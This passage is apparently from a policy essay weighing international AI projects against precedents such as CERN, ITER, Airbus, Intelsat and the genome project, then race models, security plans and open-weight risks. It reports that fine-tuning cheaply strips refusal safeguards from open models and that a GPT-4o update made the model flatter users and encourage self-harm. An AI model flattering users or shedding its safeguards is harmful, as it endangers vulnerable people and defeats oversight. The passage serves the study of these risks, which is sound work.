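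Frazier argues that AI lacks almost all the conditions that made CERN possible. CERN's founders were neighbours with similar aims after a war, they agreed on the purpose of the research, and they had no profits or weapons to quarrel over. Governments now want AI for their economies and their armies. South Korea aims to be a top-three AI power, France funds national champions, and even close allies restrict what they share with each other. American law, for instance, bars Japanese nationals from sensitive research that the US government sponsors.

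A supporter can reply that only CERN's way of sharing costs needs copying, because a treaty, a contribution formula and a budget that survives elections would work as well for chips as for magnets. Part of Frazier's case also doesn't apply to a partnership of bridge powers. Frazier thinks an AI body would need many more members than CERN had at its founding, but that claim is about a body that studies risks for the whole world, and a dozen like-minded countries could train a model on their own.

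This reply is weakened by the fact that CERN's members could pay without a guaranteed return because its work had little commercial value. The European laboratory that Juijn and colleagues proposed would also be much larger, costing about €10 billion a year, roughly seven times CERN's annual budget. And CERN could take from 1994, when it approved the Large Hadron Collider, until 2008 to switch it on and still have the most powerful machine in the world, because no company was trying to build a better one.

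### ITER and the price of fair shares

Fusion power could one day be very valuable, so the members of ITER, an international fusion project, have bargained hard over its terms. The project grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States left in 1999 and rejoined in 2003. Japan and the EU then argued over where to build the reactor until 2005, when Japan gave up its bid in return for extra contracts and the right to name the first director-general. The members signed the final agreement in 2006, 21 years after the meeting. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9% each.

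Around nine tenths of the ITER members' contributions were to be finished components, which each member orders from its own industry and ships to southern France. Every member wanted its companies to learn how to build a reactor, so the members divided up even single systems. Six of the seven made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. Europe and South Korea split the nine sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot fuel. When the first sections arrived, their edges were too far from the design to be welded as planned, and engineers also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the heat shields. The central organisation had to fit the parts together, but the suppliers worked for seven separate national or regional agencies.

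In 2006 the members of ITER, the international fusion project, expected to start the machine in 2016 and spend about €5 billion on construction. Ten years later the start had moved to 2025 and the estimate was about €20 billion. The plan announced in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034 and adds €5 billion. The machine should be more complete when it starts than under the earlier plans, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Nobody knows the exact total, because each member keeps its own accounts for the parts it supplies.

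Dividing the work was a political choice rather than a technical need, and it made every mistake slower to fix. The pandemic, nuclear safety rules and the fact that nobody had built such a machine before also caused delays.

ITER has spread know-how among its members fairly well, which was the purpose of the expensive division of work. It has not held back private rivals. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company founded in 2018, had raised close to $3 billion by 2025 for a much smaller reactor. The reactor's magnets use a newer kind of superconductor that manufacturers could not supply in quantity when ITER's designers chose theirs. A shared AI project that fixed its chips and methods in a treaty would likewise be committed to outdated technology within a year or two.

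### Airbus caught up, slowly

Airbus divided its work by country too, and it succeeded. In the late 1960s three American companies, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, dominated the market for large airliners. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to build a large airliner together. The British government pulled out two years later, but a British firm kept making the wings, and Britain's state-owned manufacturer joined as a full partner in 1979. The first model, the A300, entered service in 1974 and hardly sold at first, but the governments kept funding the project. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, thirty-six years after the original agreement.

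The partners in Airbus were aircraft manufacturers, several of them state-owned. From 1979 the French and German partners each held 37.9% of the consortium, the British 20% and the Spanish 4.2%. Each specialised in the same parts of the aircraft from one model to the next, which gave them decades of practice that ITER's suppliers never had. Airbus also had customers who could buy from Boeing instead, so the partners found out quickly when national interests had made an aircraft worse.

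The old divisions could still cause trouble. In 2006 the wiring for the A380, a double-decker airliner, did not fit because the German and French sites had used different versions of the same design software. The aircraft was about two years late.

Governments supported Airbus mainly through "launch aid", loans for developing new aircraft that the company repaid from sales. If an aircraft failed commercially, the governments lost their money. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization in 2004 and largely won. By the American count, Airbus had received $18 billion in loans on favourable terms, though the subsidy itself was smaller. The WTO also found that Boeing had received billions of dollars in improper support, much of it through research for NASA. It eventually authorised tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year and $4 billion of American ones, and the two sides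 suspended the tariffs in 2021. A public AI company that sold its services abroad could expect similar complaints.

| Year | Airbus deliveries | Boeing deliveries | Airbus share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 305 | 281 | 52% |
| 2018 | 800 | 806 | 50% |
| 2024 | 766 | 348 | 69% |

Boeing had a strike and serious quality problems in 2024, so the last row flatters Airbus.

Airbus is the best precedent for governments creating a rival to dominant American companies, but a weaker one for making a market less concentrated. Lockheed gave up airliners in the early 1980s and Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997, which left a duopoly. Airbus was only one reason, since Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had already damaged each other by selling two very similar aircraft. Two equal firms score 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, where a higher score means more concentration, while the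 chatbot market scores just under 4,000 by visits. Without Airbus, Boeing might well have had a near-monopoly, which would have been worse for airlines. The technology stayed with the manufacturers and their suppliers, and other countries got more choice of aircraft but not the means to build them.

### Intelsat let the leader share on its own terms

Airbus was an answer to American dominance. In satellites, the dominant country invited its allies in. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) calls this proof that countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful intellectual work.)

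The United States could have built the network alone but chose not to, mainly because of the Cold War. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in space and influence in developing countries. The likely alternative was a private system run by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly the profitable routes between rich countries. Congress therefore created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 and told it to build a global system with other nations. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, and in 1964 the United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements.

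Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States got 60.1%, helped by a rule that counted long domestic calls to places like Hawaii. New members would dilute everyone's share, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, budgets, contracts and launches needed only 8.5% on top of the American votes, which the United States could get without Europe. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

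The allies accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. The United States had given up later influence so that it could move quickly and control the first decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

The project moved quickly because one member already had the technology, the money and a contractor. The first satellite went up in April 1965, eight months after the interim agreements, but COMSAT had ordered it before the allies signed anything. The network covered the world in time for the moon landing in 1969. A partnership of bridge powers would have no member in that position.

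Intelsat spread satellite communications widely. By 1996 it had 139 member countries and charged the same rates everywhere, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Members also had free access to its inventions and technical data. Access to rockets was more restricted. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their own communications satellite in 1974, they had to use an American rocket, and the United States agreed only on condition that they did not run the satellite commercially. This helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

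Private companies had to wait much longer to compete with Intelsat, which kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Its members deliberately protected this position. Hecker explains in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (2005) that satellites were risky and expensive at first, so a single worldwide organisation seemed the best way to provide them. By the 1980s private companies could afford their own, and President Reagan opened the American market to them in 1984. PanAmSat launched the first rival commercial system in 1988.

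The old arrangements still hindered competition. Many of the national telephone companies that owned Intelsat also decided who could operate satellite services in their countries. Competitors told GAO that some authorities licensed ground stations only if they used Intelsat's satellites, while others charged prohibitive fees. Intelsat also paid little tax and was immune from lawsuits, and rival systems had to show that they would not cause it significant economic harm. For telephone calls, serious competition came instead from fibre-optic cables, which reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996.

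Intelsat's owners came to find the structure a burden too, because so many governments were slow to reach agreement. They turned it into a private company in 2001, and four private investors bought it in 2005. Intelsat was set up partly to prevent a monopoly but became one itself, and governments took seventeen years to dismantle that monopoly after they decided to allow competition. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) nevertheless takes Intelsat as the model for an American-led AI project.

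### The genome race

The Human Genome Project is the only one of the five in which a public consortium raced a private company to the same goal. It began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. Public funders and charities paid laboratories in six countries, and those in the United States and Britain did most of the work. From 1996 the laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours, partly to discourage anyone from patenting genes.

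In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the whole human genome within three years. The public project had been aiming for a near-perfect sequence. It responded by moving its completion date up to 2003 and adding a rough draft before then. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped, and the public project completed its version in April 2003.

The public project and Celera helped each other. Many observers credit Celera with speeding up the public effort. *Academic medical centers as innovation ecosystems to address population –omics challenges* calls the public project a "critical catalyst" for Celera's creation and traces a key part of the company's method to two academic scientists. Celera could also download the public data for free every day while withholding its own, but the public project's openness did not stop it from finishing.

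Between 2001 and 2003, Celera sold access to genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Drug companies paid $5–15 million a year, although they knew the same data would soon be free. Celera's founder, Craig Venter, said of them, "They didn't want to wait for it." AI customers make much the same choice when they pay many times more for a model that is a few months ahead.

This period allowed an unusually clean test of how much closed data hinders later research and product development. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010, final version 2013) examined 27,882 genes, 1,682 of which Celera had held. Academics could use Celera's data free for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced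 in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

That comparison exaggerates the damage, because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore followed individual genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. Williams also compared Celera's genes only with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict the year of its release. Scientists' knowledge of the genes released in 2003 remained about a year behind their knowledge of those released in 2002. Overall, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

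The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If Celera's arrival made the whole genome available two years earlier, the benefit could easily outweigh the loss on 6% of the genes. Williams suggests that governments might have done better to pay Celera a lump sum and publish its data.

Patents seem to have done less harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found that, on average, the patents had no important effect on later research. A likely reason for the difference is that a patent makes the invention public, whereas Celera controlled access to its data by contract. Leading AI companies rely on secrecy and contracts much more than on patents, so Celera is the closer comparison. But the companies' terms are less of an obstacle than Celera's were,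 because a developer can pay a listed price for access to a model without negotiating a share of future profits. The restrictions probably do the most harm to research that needs a model's weights.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Some useful features of these projects don't depend on the technology. Members can contribute according to national income, as at CERN. They can sign a quick interim agreement and improve it later, as Intelsat's members did. Intelsat also gave contracts to a member's companies only if their price and quality were competitive. That suits a fast-moving field much better than ITER's approach of dividing components among its members.

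Earlier projects differ most from frontier AI in how fast their fields moved. The human genome stayed the same while two teams sequenced it, so the public project had to succeed only once. Airliners sell for decades, so Airbus had time to spend thirty-six years catching up. CERN took about eight years to get from de Broglie's proposal to its first accelerator. An AI project that started now and took as long would train its first model around 2034.

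A public AI project without the leading companies would also have to discover their unpublished methods for itself while they kept advancing. Airbus, Intelsat and the public genome project did not face this problem. Airbus's partners had built jet airliners before, the public genome laboratories knew as much about sequencing as Celera did, and Intelsat got its technology from the leading country.

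Commercial value makes cooperation harder but not impossible. Countries cooperated on both Intelsat and Airbus, but Intelsat was legally protected from competitors for about twenty years, and Airbus received large loans and faced a seventeen-year trade dispute. Scientists at CERN didn't have to deal with such commercial issues. AI's supply chain might make cooperation easier, because the United States depends on Taiwan for chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Forethought points out that US allies had much less to offer in the 1960s.

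None of the five projects had to guard anything quite like model weights. Nobody could steal a collider or a satellite network, and stealing the genome data would have been pointless because it was free. The closest parallel is rocket technology, which could also carry nuclear warheads and which the United States refused to share. Nuclear weapons control is less comparable because the IAEA inspects other people's facilities and does not build reactors of its own. The genome project's rule of publishing everything within a day therefore suits safety findings and ordinary research, but not the weights of a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

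## Would a shared project be safer than competing companies?

A single joint project could well be safer than several competing companies, as long as it keeps a clear lead and nobody steals its models. The case for a public rival to the companies is weaker, since it leaves them racing and may add one more competitor.

### The claimed gains

The main safety argument for a merger is that it would reduce race pressure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers wish, "or claim to wish", to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake them. A single project without competitors could choose its own balance between capability and safety. This helps only if the wish is sincere, because developers who want to advance quickly could still do so after a merger.

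A merger would also put safety experts to work on the same system. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, compares AI development to a world where each architect designs buildings alone because they can't or won't team up, even though some of the best think a mistake could kill everyone. Today the best safety engineer helps only one company, and perhaps not the one with the most advanced model. Companies could pool some of this expertise without merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust law can deter them even where the fear is unfounded, so clearer law might achieve part of what a merger would.

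A shared project would give outside scientists better access to frontier models. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, mostly either work for a leading company or study open models that are somewhat behind the frontier. A joint project could let outsiders study its best model on site or through specially designed remote access. Companies could offer this too, but they have commercial secrets to protect from each other.

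If a model failed its safety tests, a joint project could stop work on it without losing customers to a rival. It could also protect a single set of model weights better than several companies could each protect their own, since a thief needs to find only one company with weak security. But a theft from the joint project would do more damage, because the project would hold everyone's best methods.

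### Brundage's plan puts security first

Brundage's plan, from late 2024, tries to secure these gains by doing things in a particular order. A small but growing group of companies and countries would take four steps, with some overlap:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Work together on safety research, and agree on methods, tests and limits on risk.
3. Scale AI up well beyond human intelligence.
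4. Distribute it around the world, partly in weaker versions.

Security comes first because each later step gives thieves something more valuable to steal. Brundage expects that if the companies pooled their methods today, reckless actors would probably get the results. He writes that current data centres are either large and insecure or small and secure, and the project would need large, secure ones. He aims for the highest of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and would test the defences with regular break-in attempts. Good security also makes the next step possible, because a project can let foreign scientists examine a model only if its staff are confident that the scientists can't leave with a copy.

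To limit what one spy or defector could learn, Brundage suggests trying to divide the technical secrets among separate parts of the project, but this conflicts with the idea of putting all the experts on the same system. He accepts that the project might have to abandon this division if so much secrecy made outsiders distrust it.

In the second step, companies would attack each other's models to find weaknesses, use existing AI to automate safety research, and combine their safety policies into one. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk to accept, for example whether the next level of capability is worth a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The project would pool its chips and methods to build something more capable only after this work was done.

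Brundage expects progress to speed up at that point. Chips that had been running safety research would become available for other work, one project would have the compute that several used to divide, and each company probably knows things that the others don't. The faster progress is part of the safety argument because the project needs a large lead to get what Brundage calls "breathing room". If the lead is large enough, a small outside project can't win even by ignoring safety.

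A merged project would have little room to slow down at present, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the closed ones. If the leading American companies merged tomorrow and stopped, others could catch up in roughly that time. The merged project could widen its lead by going faster, but it would then take some of the risks the merger was meant to avoid. Brundage concedes that competent outsiders would limit how long the project could slow down, and that his plan is not enough by itself to solve this problem.

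He also thinks that even a relatively reckless version of the scale-up might be safer than the present course. By contrast, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, warns that a project under the direct control of the US government could damage national security more than the status quo if it lacked enough caution and security. The warning seems sounder than Brundage's optimism, because a careless joint project, unlike a careless company, would have no competitors whose models might behave better and make its failings obvious.

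### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about race pressure into a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

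Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team gives up a tiny amount of safety, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

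*s* × *e* ÷ µ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*).

If the formula gives 1 or more, the team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
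|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding a team makes the race more dangerous in every column, and reducing enmity makes it safer. But an extra team adds less risk when many are already racing. In the simplest version with full enmity, a third team raises the risk by 17 percentage points, while a sixth raises it by only 3, from 80% to 83%. So if five companies are already racing all out, a public rival adds little to the danger.

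Each successive merger lowers the risk more than the one before. Going from five teams to four lowers it by 5 points, but going from two to one lowers it by 50, because a single team has nobody to beat and takes full precautions. A partial merger that leaves two determined competitors therefore misses most of the benefit.

A single team has zero risk in this model because the model assumes that disasters happen only when teams cut corners. But nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe, so a lone project that tried its hardest could still fail. The model is useful for judging how much danger the race adds, but not the total danger.

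The results also don't hold for all parameter values. A high µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ = 5, enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If everyone knows everyone's capability, however, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10% to 22%. AI companies are probably closer to this second case because they can test each other's released models, although they can't see unreleased ones.

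Enmity may matter as much as the number of teams. In the simplest version of the formula, risk depends only on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so five companies with an enmity of 0.4 run the same risk, 50%, as two hostile blocs with an enmity of 1. A merger of Western companies that turned a commercial race into a national one against China might therefore not reduce the risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. The formula also suggests an easier policy than merging. If the winner credibly promised to share the technology or the profits, the others would mind losing less and have less reason to cut corners.

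### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They study two states and vary how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both are more careful. The risk usually grows as a race becomes more decisive, which the researchers expect to happen in its final stages, when everyone can see what has to be done.

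They also partly reverse the earlier finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy except in highly decisive races. They cite the Soviet Union's boasts about its missiles as one example of what false information can do. The United States believed it was far behind and built rapidly, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. A public laboratory that reported honestly on its progress could prevent some such misjudgements, but if it was close to the leaders near the end of the race, its reports might frighten them into taking more risks.

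Armstrong's model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors make safety depend on the loser's precautions too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but only partly controls overall safety. Their version is closer to the situation in AI, where a company in fourth place could still have a serious accident. Their result also counts against adding another frontier developer, even a well-meaning one.

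A project that is behind may also take more risks with safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a laggard with no real chance of winning waits until it understands the technology, but one fairly close to a leader it hates takes risks. In that second case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a simple race on people. Pairs of anonymous players, each representing a company, chose between safe and unsafe development over about ten rounds, and whoever had taken the most steps at the end won. Players who fell behind developed less safely. A public project run by bridge powers would start behind, but most of its members are American allies, so it would probably have less reason to take such risks than China would.

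The numbers are much larger in the newest model, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which considers three companies on the way from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A merged project that cared about all its members would presumably choose something like the slower pace. But that pace takes 51 months longer than racing, so a project with a four-month lead couldn't come close to it unless everyone else slowed down too.

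In this model too, each company races harder when there are more of them, because each then takes into account a smaller share of the danger its speed adds.

Companies might sometimes hold back without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose disaster risk depends on how far AI has run ahead of safety research. Under some conditions, one stable outcome is for the firms to pause when they are level and AI is only a little too far ahead, but to race once it is much too far ahead, probably because each further step then adds less risk. If this is right, restraint is easiest to arrange early, before safety research has fallen far behind.

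In all of these models, a close contest for a large prize can lead sensible people to take risks that none of them would take alone. The models don't show how large the effect is in practice, because nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for real AI companies.

### Does a public rival make the race worse?

Whether a shared project would be safer depends mostly on how capable it is. In the 2013 model, when all teams know each other's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second-best team, divided by enmity. Teams further behind don't affect it. A public project that stays a year behind the leading companies therefore adds almost no race pressure, but it also does little to hold down their prices or protect its members from losing access. A project close enough to do those things would also put more pressure on the leaders to race.

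Supporters reply that a public laboratory could make everyone safer in other ways, because it has no shareholders and can publish what it learns. The Centre for Future Generations would make research on interpretability and reliability central to its proposed European laboratory. Two independent expert boards, one for the laboratory's mission and one for scaling and deployment, would check whether the work served its goals, though the member countries would keep final control. Unlike academics, the laboratory's researchers could test a safety method while training a large model. If the method worked and cost little, companies would find it harder to claim they couldn't afford it, and regulators could point to a working example.

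This is a good argument for the research, but it has limits. Stafford and his co-authors describe "risk compensation", in which developers may respond to a safer technology by using more dangerous versions of it sooner. Small safety improvements can then increase the total risk, although large enough ones still reduce it. In Gan's model, requiring every company to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe in a race only from 75% to 54%. That would be worthwhile, but a slower pace reduces the risk far more.

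A public rival would also face competitive pressure itself. The Centre wants its laboratory to make AI trustworthy and to keep Europe competitive. If a promising model failed a safety test, these aims would conflict, and governments that had spent €30 billion on catching up would be reluctant to announce a delay.

Gan finds one circumstance in which openness ends the race entirely. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This result doesn't support LAION's plan, because a public laboratory that publishes by itself doesn't have the same effect. The companies can use its findings and keep their own secret, so its openness mainly helps them move faster.

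Bridge powers could also offer not to race. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one line of development, and the leader shares knowledge from other fields in return. Such a deal can sometimes reduce the risk without an outside enforcer, because both sides would lose by breaking it. For countries that mainly want reliable access to good AI, this might be better than building a frontier model, if the United States were willing to agree to it.

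### A laboratory for safety research only

The "AI Safety Project" proposed by Ho and colleagues would not add a competitor, because it would study other developers' frontier models rather than build its own. Its value would therefore depend on how much access those developers gave it. With that access, its staff might copy a model's weights, collect its answers to imitate it, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. To reduce these risks, Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information and controlling access to the models, while keeping enough internal review to ensure the research is sound.

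The laboratory could do a good deal with limited access to models. Ho and his co-authors point out that researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities using only remote access. Interpretability work needs the weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model, so a safety laboratory could start on today's fairly advanced open-weight models without asking any company's permission. It would still miss problems that first appear in the newest models, and those problems matter most for deciding whether to continue.

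For those, it would need the companies' cooperation or a law. Elliot Jones, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, notes that the leading companies have promised some researchers access to their models, but doubts that voluntary promises will mean much without legal requirements like those that make aerospace firms share safety information. Even if companies published their safety findings, outsiders would learn of a problem later than the people who discovered it. But a central laboratory would have one clear advantage over the companies because it could compare all their models on the same tests.

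An international laboratory's distance from the companies is a safeguard, but it also has disadvantages. Safety researchers may do their best work alongside the people who build the models, and a company that lost its safety team to the laboratory could become more dangerous. Joint appointments would help, as Ho and his co-authors suggest, but they would also make the laboratory more dependent on the companies it examines. Jones also worries about that dependence, and thinks CERN's system of one vote for each member state could partly protect against it.

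### Safety research can make AI more capable

Pooling safety research may also speed up the technology it is meant to control. For example, safety researchers helped develop training with human feedback to make models do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into successful products. Better ways of finding a model's mistakes also help developers fix them, so customers trust the model with more work.

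This problem is especially serious in Brundage's plan. Its second step would assemble chips and automated researchers for safety work, and its third would use them to build more capable AI. He also expects the joint safety work to create "soft pressure" to merge capabilities development, as it becomes clear whose methods and teams cope best. If the partners fell out or lost patience between the two steps, they would leave knowing more about how to build powerful AI, but with no shared limits on using it.

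The problem is smaller for a laboratory that builds no models, and it varies with the kind of research. Tests for dangerous abilities, better security for model weights and methods for detecting theft add little to a model's capabilities, while research on making models follow complicated instructions reliably adds much more. A safety laboratory could favour research that adds little and hold back some results from research that adds more, but it would then publish less than its supporters promise.

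### Restricting only the most dangerous AI

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes giving an international project a monopoly on only part of frontier AI development. The monopoly would cover very large training runs that aim at AI able to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could keep developing everything else.

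MacAskill focuses on AI research because he thinks it causes most of the other dangers. Once AI can do all the research, progress could become extremely fast. Developers might then go quickly from systems they can easily control to ones they can't, governments would have little time to react, and a small lead could become decisive.

MacAskill would enforce the monopoly either by requiring permission for very large training runs or by outlawing systems with the forbidden abilities. Only a few companies can afford such runs, so inspectors could test models repeatedly during training or even work inside the companies. He thinks few would cheat, since they could make plenty of money legally and cheating would risk their right to train models at all.

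Governments would also speed up the development of AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as systems for forecasting, analysing policy, working through ethical questions and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could fund these systems through grants, prizes or promises to buy, or have the international project build them. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race, because they would still get most of the benefits of AI. Some of these systems would benefit a country even if its rival had them. For example, both sides in a dispute would gain if they had AI that was good at finding acceptable treaties.

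This would be easier for companies to accept than a complete merger, and it addresses the possibility that leads will compound. But it requires regulators to distinguish AI that helps with AI research from AI that is merely good at programming. MacAskill admits that the project might miss some dangerous abilities, or that outsiders might add forbidden abilities to a permitted model with a little further training. But he argues that the law punishes financial fraud without defining every form of it.

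The comparison with fraud is weaker for a product that companies already sell. As Rendall and colleagues note, AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and the same agents write ordinary business software. A strict rule would have to restrict one of the industry's most profitable products, while a lenient one would let companies keep improving their models' general programming ability until the models could automate most AI research anyway.

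## Can advanced models be shared widely without making misuse easier?

Even a carefully built model can help a criminal who gets hold of a copy. Open release spreads AI more effectively than anything else because nobody can take the model back, which also makes it dangerous. A public project can release most models without adding much risk. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the project should probably publish a version that wasn't trained on the relevant biology and keep the full one on its own computers. Leaving out training material works less well for preventing hacking, and somebody still controls who may use the full version.

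### Many examiners, no recall

LAION's first argument for openness is that it lets researchers inspect models. With the weights and training data, they can find out what a model has learned and how it works, which Schuhmann and colleagues call impossible when researchers can only use it through a company's online service. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* adds that authorities could audit open models too. Users would also keep control of their data. On this view, secrecy mainly protects companies, and overbroad safety rules might "entrench proprietary gatekeepers" by driving out open developers.

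*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders study the safety of a model near the frontier. But someone also has to fix the faults they find. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o turned out to make the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the faulty one could keep using it.

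Developers who publish weights don't necessarily publish much about safety. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for popular 2025 models from ten developers. Six mentioned removing harmful material from the training data or something similar, one reported testing how the model responds to deliberate tampering, and none described a staged release. The developers may have done more than they documented. A public project that published its tests and methods as well as its weights would still be an improvement, and this is probably the best part of LAION's safety argument.

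### Why models differ from ordinary software

The classic case for restriction is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had done far more good than harm until then, and thought existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected that some later models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

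They argued that open-source software is a poor comparison. When someone finds a bug in a program, a programmer can usually write a fix, and users want to install it. Faults in a model take longer to study and often have no simple fix. Even when there is a fix, attackers will not install it, and they can train the model further to remove its safeguards or teach it new skills.

Later research supports the point about safeguards. Companies protect closed models by training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning abusive users. Anyone who runs an open model can switch off the filters and can't be banned. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo that. Researchers who develop tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights. When other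 teams tested such methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. They add that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two leading Chinese open models on hacking tasks.

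### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can limit what a model could reveal by removing dangerous material from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. A program first searched every document for suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter excluded any document with two or more such terms, which removed 8–9% of all documents. In the milder version, a second program checked some of the suspicious documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

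The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also stayed ignorant through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. (The researchers measured this with questions about related but harmless biology.)

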